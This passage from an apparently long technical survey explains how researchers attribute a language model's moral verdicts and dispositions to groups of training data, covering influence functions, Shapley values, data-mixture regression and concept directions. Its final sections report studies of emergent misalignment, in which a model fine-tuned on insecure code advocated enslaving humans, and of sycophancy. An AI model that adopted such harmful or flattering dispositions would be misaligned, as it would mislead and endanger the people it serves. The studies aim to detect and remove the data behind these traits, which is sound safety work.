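They also examined naturally occurring groups, such as the examples that each paid worker had written for a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. The most productive worker had written 35,000, and retraining, which is quick for a small classifier, confirmed that removing them all made the classifier worse overall. In a language model, a large group of examples could also have little influence on a verdict, or make it less likely.

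Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, tried to correct the straight-line approximation that predicts how the parameters move. If the group makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, their formula divides the usual shift by $1-p$, since the remaining examples gain weight. A further term compares the curvature of the group's losses with that of the whole dataset's. In the model that averages 100 numbers, $p$ is 0.5, so the predicted fall doubles from 0.25 to the correct 0.50. The further term is zero because every document's loss has the same curvature.

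The correction worked well for logistic regression, especially with large groups. It improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half of a dataset of handwritten digits was removed. But in a small neural network with two hidden layers, both the usual sum and the corrected version underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

### When a linear model of the data is enough

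A researcher can train many models on random subsets of the data instead of extrapolating from one trained model. A linear datamodel, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses regression across these models to predict a behaviour by adding up one coefficient for each example in a model's training subset. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a sum can predict well in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*.

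A model's behaviour can be treated as a function of which examples are in the training set, where each is included independently with probability $p$. Any such function is the sum of a constant, a part for each example, a part for each pair, a part for each set of three, and so on. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-example parts, so its error consists of the parts that depend on two or more examples together. Averaged over random training sets, the effect of deleting a group is likewise the sum of its members' individual influences plus a remainder from interactions within the group.

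A group's influence can be much larger than the sum of its members' influences when a behavior depends on a threshold. Suppose a model condemns snooping only if more than half of 100 relevant documents are in its training data. With all 100 present, deleting any one of them, or even 49, has no effect, but deleting 50 makes the model stop condemning snooping. For a threshold like this, Saunshi and colleagues prove that when examples are more likely than not to be present, the ratio of the group's effect to the sum of individual influences can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

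Part of the problem can come from the scale of measurement. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, whereas log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, have no such limits. For a smoother version of the threshold, Saunshi and colleagues show that the influences add up exactly on the log-odds scale. Suppose, in another invented example, that the odds of condemnation start at 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and each of two groups multiplies them by 27. One group raises the probability to 0.75 and both raise it to 0.988. The groups look redundant on the probability scale, since the addition effects sum to 1.30 and the joint effect is only 0.89, but there is no interaction on the log-odds scale because each group adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

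The redundant groups in the table, by contrast, interact even in log-odds. If their effects added up on that scale, training on both would give a probability of about 0.998, but it gives 0.90. A researcher who reports an interaction therefore has to state the scale, and an interaction that appears in both probability and log-odds is better evidence that the groups are redundant.

Saunshi and colleagues also estimated how well linear datamodels fit 1,000 test examples. They measured the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong label. For almost half the examples, interactions between training examples accounted for less than a tenth of this measure's total squared size. That total includes the measure's constant part, so a prediction that barely depends on the training data also counts as a good fit. The fit was worst for examples near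 the boundary between two labels. If moral verdicts behave similarly, sums of influences would be least reliable for the dilemmas on which a model is most undecided. This is a guess, since the experiments used ordinary classification.

### A correction for pairs of examples

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move and correct the other approximation, the one for how the behaviour responds. Their estimate of the leave-group-out effect is

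$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(G) = \frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top} u_G \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_G^{\top} H_f\, u_G, \qquad u_G = \sum_{i\in G} u_i$$

The first term is the usual sum. In the second, $H_f$ is the curvature of the behaviour, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. It is different from $H$, the curvature of the training loss, which is already part of every $u_i$. Multiplying out the second term produces a contribution for each pair of examples:

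$$\kappa(i,j) = u_i^{\top} H_f\, u_j$$

Some of these contributions pair an example with itself. They improve the estimate for that one example and would be there even if it were the only one in the group. The interaction comes from pairs of different examples. Subtracting the corrected estimates for the members from the corrected estimate for the group leaves

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(G) - \sum_{i\in G}\hat{\mathcal{I}}(\{i\}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\kappa(i,j)$$

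Heo and colleagues assume that $f$ is a loss, so lower values are better. A positive $\kappa$ then indicates redundancy. Suppose a model has one parameter, and removing either of two documents moves it by one unit. The loss initially rises by 0.02 per unit, and its curvature is 0.01. Removing one document raises the loss by 0.02 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.025. Removing both moves the parameter by two units and raises the loss by 0.06, which is 0.01 more than the sum of the two separate increases.

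When documents are added, the first term of the estimate changes sign, but the second does not, because it depends on the square of the shift. Adding another copy of one document lowers the loss by 0.015, but adding copies of both lowers it by 0.02, which is less than the sum of 0.03. The same positive $\kappa$ therefore makes the sum too small for removal and too large for addition.

A negative $\kappa$ indicates complementarity. All these signs reverse if $f$ is a quantity that a helpful document raises, such as the probability of condemnation. On that scale, the −0.74 for the redundant groups corresponds exactly to what the pairwise terms estimate.

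Heo and colleagues show that in logistic regression with two labels, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because together the differently labeled examples show where the boundary lies. They extend the argument to neural classifiers. A corpus may contain comparable pairs for moral verdicts, such as one story in which a man secretly reads his wife's messages and another in which she has asked him to read them. Together the stories could teach a model that permission makes the difference. But a language model learns from them by predicting words, not by classifying acts as right or wrong, so the result for classifiers doesn't transfer directly.

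Heo and colleagues tested the estimator on six combinations of dataset and model. Four involved images, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. In the other two, models predicted the strength of concrete and the severity of Parkinson's symptoms. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples that the model treated alike, and retrained the model without each group in turn. Their estimator had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results in all six, improving on the usual sum by as much as 0.67. They chose groups of similar examples because additive methods tend to fail on them, so the gain may be smaller for more varied groups.

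They also tested Basu and colleagues' correction and found it unstable. Adding it to their own estimator either barely changed the correlation or made it substantially worse. Their explanation is that a neural network's best parameters need not change smoothly as the group's weight changes, so a second-order formula for that change may be meaningless. Basu and colleagues had reported a slight improvement for their own neural network, but the correlation there was not significant.

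In a larger experiment, Heo and colleagues used the estimator to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tasks in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. Their procedure picks one example at a time and lowers the ranking of candidates that resemble those already chosen. The model's average score was 66.85 with these examples, compared with 57.31 with examples chosen by additive influence and 63.00 with examples chosen at random. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 19.35 with examples chosen by additive influence and 46.75 with random ones.

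Picking the most influential examples can be worse than picking at random, because high-scoring examples often resemble one another, so each new one adds little. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, when the additive method was limited to a small number of examples, it chose them from only a few of the ten digits, and the resulting classifier did badly on the other digits.

The Llama experiment shows that allowing for redundancy helps when choosing data. It doesn't show that the estimator predicts leave-group-out effects in language models, since Heo and colleagues made that comparison only on the small models. None of the tasks involved a moral verdict.

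The estimator's formula also causes it to miss some interactions. If the behaviour is a linear function of the parameters, $H_f$ is zero and so is the correction. This is true of the model that averages 100 numbers, where the usual sum was wrong by half. The estimator can also miss redundancy among more than two groups. Suppose three groups of text are each enough on their own to give a verdict a probability of 0.90. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction measured from the full corpus is zero. The verdict would therefore seem to have no source among the three groups, even though removing all three lowers its probability to 0.10.

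### Dividing a joint effect into shares

People often want to know how much of a verdict came from each source, which requires shares that add up to the whole. The best-known way to produce them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine that the groups join the corpus one after another, and record how much each one changes the behaviour when it joins. A group's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For $k$ groups,

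$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq K\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}} - f_S\big]$$

where $K$ is the set of all groups and the sum runs over every set $S$ that could already be in the corpus when group $i$ joins.

Two groups can join in only two orders. In the redundant case, A changes the probability by 0.78 if it joins first and by 0.04 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.41. B's changes are 0.76 and 0.02, so its share is 0.39. The two shares add up to the joint effect, 0.80. The method takes each group's addition effect and splits the interaction of −0.74 equally between them.

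No experiment could show that an equal split of the interaction is correct, because any other split would also be consistent with the four probabilities established by the four training runs. Shapley defended his method on the grounds that it alone satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, groups that always contribute equally must receive equal shares, a group that never changes anything must receive nothing, and a group's share for two behaviours added together must equal the sum of its shares for each. These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but someone asking where a verdict came from need not accept them.

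The Shapley values also don't show how much removing a group would matter. Each group receives 0.40 in the complementary case, almost the same as in the redundant case, yet removing A leaves the probability at 0.86 when the groups are redundant and at 0.10 when they are complementary. The values can also change if someone redraws the groups. Calculating them exactly is expensive, since ten groups require 1,024 training runs. These would cost about $2.8 billion at the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimated for one run.

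Biologists met the same difficulty when they tried to divide traits between genes and environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected to a statistical method that splits the variation in a trait across a population into genetic and environmental parts. He distinguished sorting cases by which of two alternative causes produced them from analysing causes that interact in every case. If two people each lay bricks, we can count the bricks to see how much of the wall each one built, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to divide the wall between them.

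*Diversity and its causes* also recounts Lewontin's point that the split depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population. The redundant groups show the same dependence. Suppose a researcher trains many models and includes B in a fraction $q$ of them. Although A itself stays the same, the average effect of adding it varies with $q$ and equals 0.78(1 − $q$) + 0.04$q$. This is about 0.71 if B is present a tenth of the time, 0.41 (also the Shapley value) if B is present half the time, and about 0.11 if B is present nine-tenths of the time.

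Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, developed the point in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) by contrasting a plant's height with the acceleration of a particle under two forces. Each force would produce a definite acceleration on its own, and the two accelerations add up, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed. Genes without an environment produce no plant, so the same question about height has no answer. Training data falls between these examples. A developer can train a model on either group alone and observe a definite probability, as with the forces, but the groups' effects don't add up, so those observations don't determine each group's share.

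The argument rules out a single division of influence that holds for every purpose, but a more specific question can still have a numerical answer. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* accepts that it makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit for a trait in a single case, but adds that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population.

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), the philosopher of science Northcott rejects analysis of variance, the usual statistical method for measuring causal responsibility. He extends Lewontin's criticism of the method as a guide to interventions and proposes another measure of causal strength.

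For the redundant groups, the three figures for A's influence are consistent because they measure different things. A developer who wants to know the effect of dropping A from the present corpus needs the removal effect, 0.04. Someone who wants to know what A can do without B needs the addition effect, 0.78. If the owners of the two collections have agreed to divide a payment by Shapley's rules, A's owner is credited with 0.41 of the joint effect of 0.80.

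A critic who says that the model condemns snooping "because of" religious writing therefore has to specify the comparison. In the complementary case, one critic could say that the verdict depends on A and another that it depends on B, and both would be right, because removing either group lowers the probability by the full 0.80.

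## Attributing a disposition to sources, languages and training stages

The division of the corpus into groups A and B in the snooping example was arbitrary. A researcher could just as well sort the same text by website, language or year, and each way of sorting would produce different groups with different influences.

Researchers can divide training data in many useful ways without examining the model. Web addresses make it easy to sort documents by site or publisher, and software can usually identify a page's language. Sorting by genre requires a classifier, which makes mistakes. Sorting by date is harder because a crawler may fetch a page years after someone wrote it. Researchers can sort preference data by annotator pool only if the developer recorded who made each choice. Training stages are easier to separate because each usually has its own dataset. Researchers can also form groups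 from a model's internal features, but people can understand groups based on publisher or language without studying the model.

### One calculation per group

In the framework that Ley and colleagues proposed in 2024, the researcher first assigns every training example to exactly one group and picks a "property function", which can be any number that depends on the model's parameters. It could be the probability of one answer, or the average probability of siding with privacy across 500 prompts. The framework can therefore attribute a disposition directly, without a separate calculation for each prompt.

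The method calculates one gradient of each group's total loss and uses it in the usual influence formula. This saves time because the gradient of a whole batch takes about as long to calculate as the gradient of one example. Once a group is too big to fit in one batch, making it bigger saves little additional time.

Ley and colleagues report that grouping made several attribution methods 10 to 50 times faster. With groups of 1,024 examples, one method's running time fell from 311 seconds to 7 on handwritten digits, and from 1,043 seconds to 100 on a task in which BERT, a small language model, decides whether a sentence answers a question. They did not test the framework on a model that generates text.

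A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so it hides the differences between them. Ley and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the digits and used influence scores to find them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the method above scored 0.637 with single examples and 0.642 with groups of 64, but only 0.529 with groups of 256. Large groups worked better for choosing which data to discard. After the researchers removed the half of the sentence data ranked least useful, accuracy was 84.2% with groups of 1,024 and 64.8% with single examples. This may be because errors in the individual scores partly cancel when they are added together.

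The best groups consisted of examples with similar gradients. Even the most influential random group of 64 was about half helpful and half harmful examples. A publisher's articles could be just as mixed. A newspaper that prints both strict and permissive advice about privacy may have a total score near zero, even though many of its columns affect the model's verdict on snooping.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a text that the model has generated. They make two copies of the model and briefly train one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. Then they measure each training passage's loss under both copies. The larger the difference, the higher the passage's attribution score.

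The idea relies on a symmetry in the influence formula:

$$\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

The left-hand side describes how training on passage $z$ affects the output, and the right-hand side describes how training on the output affects the loss on $z$. The two sides are equal because $H$ is symmetric. For a large network, where the formula is only approximate, the equivalence is a hypothesis.

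The method needs only losses on the training text, so the same two copies can score a sentence, a book or everything from one publisher. But Berdoz and colleagues use the absolute size of the change in loss. Adding up these absolute values over a newspaper would count strict and permissive columns as influence in the same direction. Keeping the signs would solve this, but the group's score would then be another simple sum that misses interactions.

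Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small GPT-2-type models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literature. They took the 20 highest-scoring passages for a generated text, trained the model on them for one more step, and measured how much the text's probability changed. In the literary model it changed by 471%, compared with 259% for the best competing method and 43% for random passages. They suggest that influence on style is spread over many passages. They also retrained the literary model without the top passages for four generated texts, which raised the loss on those texts more than removing the passages chosen by competing methods. Literary style resembles a disposition more than a fact does, but neither test involved moral judgment.

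### Regression on data mixtures

A researcher can also vary how much of each source goes into the training data. *RegMix* (2024) does this to find good mixtures for pretraining. The researcher trains many small models on random mixtures of the sources, measures a target behaviour in each, and fits a linear regression that relates the behaviour to the proportions. The researcher then uses the regression to predict results for many untried mixtures, and trains a large model on the mixture with the best predicted result. In one illustration, the sources are Hacker News, GitHub and the philosophy archive PhilPapers, and the target is the loss on text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

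If source $j$ makes up a proportion $p_j$ of the data, the fitted equation is

$$\hat f(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\,p_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j = 1$$

Because the proportions must add up to 1, more of one source means less of another, so only differences between coefficients matter. If the coefficients for condemning snooping were 0.95 for forums and 0.60 for religious writing, moving ten percentage points of the mixture from religious writing to forums would raise the predicted probability by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.035. The leave-group-out effect instead measures what happens when a group's text is removed and not replaced, so that the corpus shrinks.

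The regression also assumes that a source has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. Suppose a corpus contains only groups A and B, and the model needs both to reach the verdict. The probability of condemnation is 0.10 if the corpus is all A or all B, and rises smoothly to 0.90 when it is half each. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced mixtures would be flat, suggesting that the proportions don't matter. Adding a term for the product of the two proportions would reveal the interaction, and the curve $0.10 + 3.2\,p_A p_B$ fits these figures. But ten sources have 45 such products, so estimating them all requires many more small models.

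The procedure also assumes that a mixture that works well in small models will work well in a large one. That may be reasonable for loss, which can be measured in a model of any size, but a tiny model may have no moral verdict to measure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found that the pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters did barely better than chance when asked directly for everyday moral judgments, while the 70-billion-parameter version was right about 75% of the time. A regression on the answers of much smaller models could fit noise.

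### Which training stage a value comes from

Much of the evidence about sources and stages concerns politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined Pythia, Falcon 2 and Olmo 3, which have largely separate pretraining corpora. They sampled documents from each corpus and used a classifier to count those supporting and opposing a position on each of eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They defined a corpus's stance on an issue as the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. They also measured how consistently each model agreed with policy statements, using many wordings of each statement.

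Across the eight issues, the stances of a model and its training data had an average correlation of 0.88. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data. The stances of Olmo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the main pretraining corpus. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model seems to be in place by the end of pretraining, but they describe their results only as associations, not as evidence of causation.

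The correlations can't show which corpus a model's stances came from, because the corpora are too similar. The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model's stances must correlate with the other corpus at 0.77 or higher, even if the model never trained on it.

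Researchers have to change the training data to find its causal effect. Bhatia and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the same base models on either the WildChat conversations or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and that of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, as 72% of the relevant examples sampled from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so the experiment shows the effect of each dataset as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of its stances.

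Bhatia and colleagues report that later training on two standard preference datasets changed the models' stances little or not at all. They think this is because the preferred and rejected answers usually differ more in style than in stance. But in their results on climate change, two of the three algorithms they tested raised support by 0.20 and 0.27.

They then built 9,453 pairs of answers that clearly disagreed and trained models to prefer the supportive answer. On immigration, direct preference optimisation moved the Llama model 0.53 towards support, while proximal policy optimisation, which penalises moving away from the starting model, did not move it. A preference dataset's influence therefore depends on the algorithm, so attributing a value to the preference stage attributes it to the dataset and the algorithm together.

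Both studies could be right about where values come from. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data leans the same way as its pretraining data on all eight issues, so a correlation across issues would barely change if fine-tuning only strengthened the model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues could detect the effect of fine-tuning because they compared datasets that lean in different directions. They did not vary the pretraining data, so their results show what fine-tuning changes in a given base model but not how much the base model contributed.

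Other experiments suggest that the base model matters too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma base models, controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data. The two families still differed in the values they rewarded. This shows an effect of the base model, but the effect may not come from pretraining text alone, because Llama and Gemma also differ in other ways.

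The experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues deal more directly with moral verdicts. They gave pretrained models claims about everyday acts, such as whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, and had an algorithm label each claim true or false without human labels. The algorithm searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and to which the model assigns a high probability, each given all the others. On one benchmark, these labels agreed with human judgments at least 81% of the time for all four models tested, more often than the chat versions' direct answers did. For everyday moral judgments on a second benchmark, the algorithm raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86%.

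Much of the ability to tell acts that people condemn from acts that they accept therefore seems to exist before post-training. The result is evidence about pretraining as a whole and doesn't separate the effect of philosophy from that of forum posts. It doesn't show the model's default verdict either, since the algorithm had to search for the labels. The benchmark questions may also have been in the pretraining data.

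A small amount of later training can change the default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural disagreement such as individualism versus collectivism, and fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, each copy chose its trained side on nearly all held-out questions. The shift was about as strong on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The copies trained on the same questions with opposite answers, so the answers must explain the difference between them. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of WildChat with Alpaca, but it concerns only which of two acceptable options a model prefers.

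Pretraining may teach a model several moral outlooks, and post-training may then select one. If so, the stages would be complementary, and no experiment could show that pretraining supplied, say, 70% of the disposition.

### Differences between languages

Language is an obvious way to divide a corpus, and models judge differently in different languages. Farid and colleagues tested 13 models in six languages on dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores alone don't show that models learn a different morality from the Hindi part of the training data.

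The experiment can't show this, because changing the language of the question doesn't change the training data. A low score in Hindi could also mean that the models understood the dilemmas less well. Farid and colleagues matched the responses of one model, OLMo 2, with its training text. Among matches with a known web address, about 97% of those for English responses were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese responses were in Chinese. Since a phrase can only match text that contains the same words, these results would be likely even if the model had learned its moral views mostly from English.

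The matches are just as hard to interpret by training stage. For English responses, 96.4% of the matches came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. That 2.8% is disproportionately large because post-training text is a tiny part of the training data, but Farid and colleagues point out that explanations in post-training data may simply resemble the model's own style of reasoning.

No published study appears to have directly measured the influence of a source, language or training stage on a moral verdict. To measure the influence of Hindi text, for example, a researcher would have to train matched models with and without it, ask both to judge the same acts in English and in Hindi, and repeat the training with several random seeds. If the two models' verdicts differed only in Hindi, the researcher would also have to check that the model trained without Hindi text could understand the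 questions.

### How the division changes the answer

Even with perfect experiments, researchers would still have to choose how to define the groups, and for some measures that choice determines the result. Suppose adding either group A or group B to the corpus raises the probability of condemnation from 0.10 to 0.90, and adding the other then has no effect. Whichever group is added first contributes the whole 0.80. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.40.

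If we divide B into two parts, each of which is also enough on its own, there are three groups. Each joins first a third of the time, so each gets 0.27. A's share falls by a third, although A, the full corpus and the model are unchanged, and the two parts of B together get 0.53. If A is the forums and B is religious writing, a critic could raise religion's share from 0.40 to 0.60 by listing Christian, Muslim and Hindu texts separately.

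The same thing happens when the groups are complementary. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which two data providers are both necessary for a result worth 1, so each is paid one half. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, both of them necessary, it receives two-thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also stop providers from gaining this way.

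The leave-group-out effect of A depends only on which documents the researcher removes, so dividing the rest of the corpus differently can't change it. But in this example, the effect is zero for A, for B and for each part of B.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, add a requirement that a group's share must not depend on how the other groups are divided. They prove that the only measure meeting both this requirement and their versions of Shapley's conditions is the sum of the Shapley values of the group's documents. Suppose A has 1,000 documents and B has 3,000, and any one document is enough for the verdict. A then gets 0.20 and B gets 0.60, however finely B is divided.

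This solution makes the result depend on what counts as a document. Treating every post in a forum thread as its own document would raise the forums' share. It also takes a lot of computation. Even with Lee and colleagues' fast approximation, the number of evaluations grows slightly faster than the number of documents, and each evaluation requires training a model.

Burnat and Davidson propose merging documents when there is evidence that they belong together, such as nearly identical text or a known common source. A sermon copied to ten websites would then count once. In their tests on artificial classification tasks, a provider who copied data across accounts received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under their method. The result depends on how similar two texts must be before they are merged. Text similarity also can't detect a provider who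 splits a collection into unrelated parts. Detecting that requires ownership information, which a web crawl may not contain.

The best way to group training data depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to license a newspaper's archive should treat the archive as one group, because the decision is whether to include it. A critic who suspects that a verdict comes from religious teaching needs to separate religious from secular text. Grouping by publisher would miss religious passages in novels and forum posts, so the critic would have to rely on a classifier. Ceron and colleagues' classifier for political leaning missed 41% of left-leaning articles in a test on news, and religious influence on a discussion of privacy could be harder to recognise.

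As *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* points out, someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports a preferred claim. They could choose among ways of grouping the data in the same way. A critic can reduce this risk by defining the groups before seeing any results and reporting whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable divisions.

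## Attributing a disposition to concepts

A critic looking for religious influence could use the model's own internal states instead of a separate classifier. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Many traits and ideas seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, called concept directions. A passage's activations lie further along a concept direction when the corresponding trait or idea is present.

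Researchers use concept directions in two ways. They can attribute a direction instead of a particular reply, asking which documents make the model more protective of privacy in general. They can also use a direction to define a group of documents, those that activate it strongly, whatever their publisher, language or date. The two uses can give different results. A news report on phone hacking might activate a privacy direction strongly without making the model any more likely to condemn a partner who snoops.

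### Finding a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

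$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{no trait}}$$

The dot product $v^\top a$, called a projection, then measures how far any other text's activations $a$ lie in the direction of the trait. Adding $v$ to the activations while the model writes, called steering, strengthens the trait.

These directions can form before the behaviour they control appears. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered the finished OLMo-3-7B chat model with vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints. Vectors from early checkpoints worked, although the directions kept changing for a while before settling.

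A sparse autoencoder finds directions without researchers having to describe the concepts first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few of many thousands of features. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

### Replacing a test output with a concept

Ordinary influence functions explain the probability of one particular text, and the highest-scoring documents often share its wording more than its meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the formula but change the behaviour. In place of the probability of a reply, they use the projection of the model's activations on a concept direction, $f_v(x;\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is a test prompt with its response. The score of a training example $z$ is then

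$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, a positive score means that extra weight on $z$ strengthens the concept. Everything else works as before, so adding up these scores over a group of documents still misses any interaction between the documents.

The method still needs test responses. Kowal and colleagues took responses from the fine-tuned model, ranked them by how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients of the top few.

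Three simplifications lead from this formula to much cheaper scores. The first replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. By the chain rule, what remains is

$$-\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, g_z$$

where $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how the activations on the test text and the training example respond to the parameters, and $g_z$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The second simplification replaces $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity as well, which leaves $-v^\top g_z$ and removes the test text altogether.

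The third simplification replaces $-g_z$, the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues treat it as proportional to the difference between the activations on the training answer $y$ and those on the answer $y'$ that the model would write itself. For a training prompt $q$, this gives

$$v^\top\big[a(q,y) - a(q,y')\big]$$

This is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed for screening fine-tuning data. Dropping the term for the model's own answer gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(q,y)$.

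The vector filter and the projection difference can rank examples differently when the model already has the trait. In an invented example, one training answer about a sister's phone has a projection of 3.0 on a privacy direction, and the model's own answer has 2.8. Another training answer, about an employer reading emails, has 1.5, and the model's own answer has 0.2. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would teach the model almost nothing new. The projection difference is 0.2 for the first example and 1.3 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

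Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The twentyfold speedup therefore comes from the vector filter. Concept Influence was no faster than an ordinary influence function, which took 1,161 seconds. These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which is computationally intensive.

The derivation makes the low-compute scores look reasonable, but it does not bound the error from replacing two large matrices with the identity. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not account for the effect of removing an example, which is what training data attribution is meant to estimate. Only retraining can show how much accuracy is lost as a result.

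### Tests on misaligned data

The main tests used emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, one each for extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples by each method, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores and trained again. A language model then graded the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy.

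In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the evil trait in every reported setting. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The harmful examples differed greatly in their effect, so merely separating them from harmless ones would not have produced the best ranking.

The vector filter and the projection difference worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with extreme opinions and evil. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the examples that made the model evil, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. Wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on many of them produces it. A similar failure for the verdict on snooping would be missing stories about jealousy that influenced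 it but never mention privacy.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the trait. Projection difference reduced sycophancy the most on the opinion and medical data. The vector filter performed best in a further test on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8 and did not reduce the model's ability to follow instructions.

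All these scores are averages over many responses, so they measure dispositions. A model could give evil answers to open questions and still judge that reading a partner's messages is wrong. The experiments show that concept directions can help find the data behind a broad trait, but whether they work for a moral verdict remains untested.

### Features as groups of documents

Kowal and colleagues also used features from a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples. Each group contains the examples that activate one feature above a threshold, so an example can belong to many groups. For a response recommending violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked the groups for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences among the most influential, whereas the top groups under Concept Influence concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

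To test these rankings, they removed whole groups, starting with the top-ranked, until they had discarded a chosen fraction of the data, then retrained the model. Choosing the groups by Concept Influence again changed the evil score more, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

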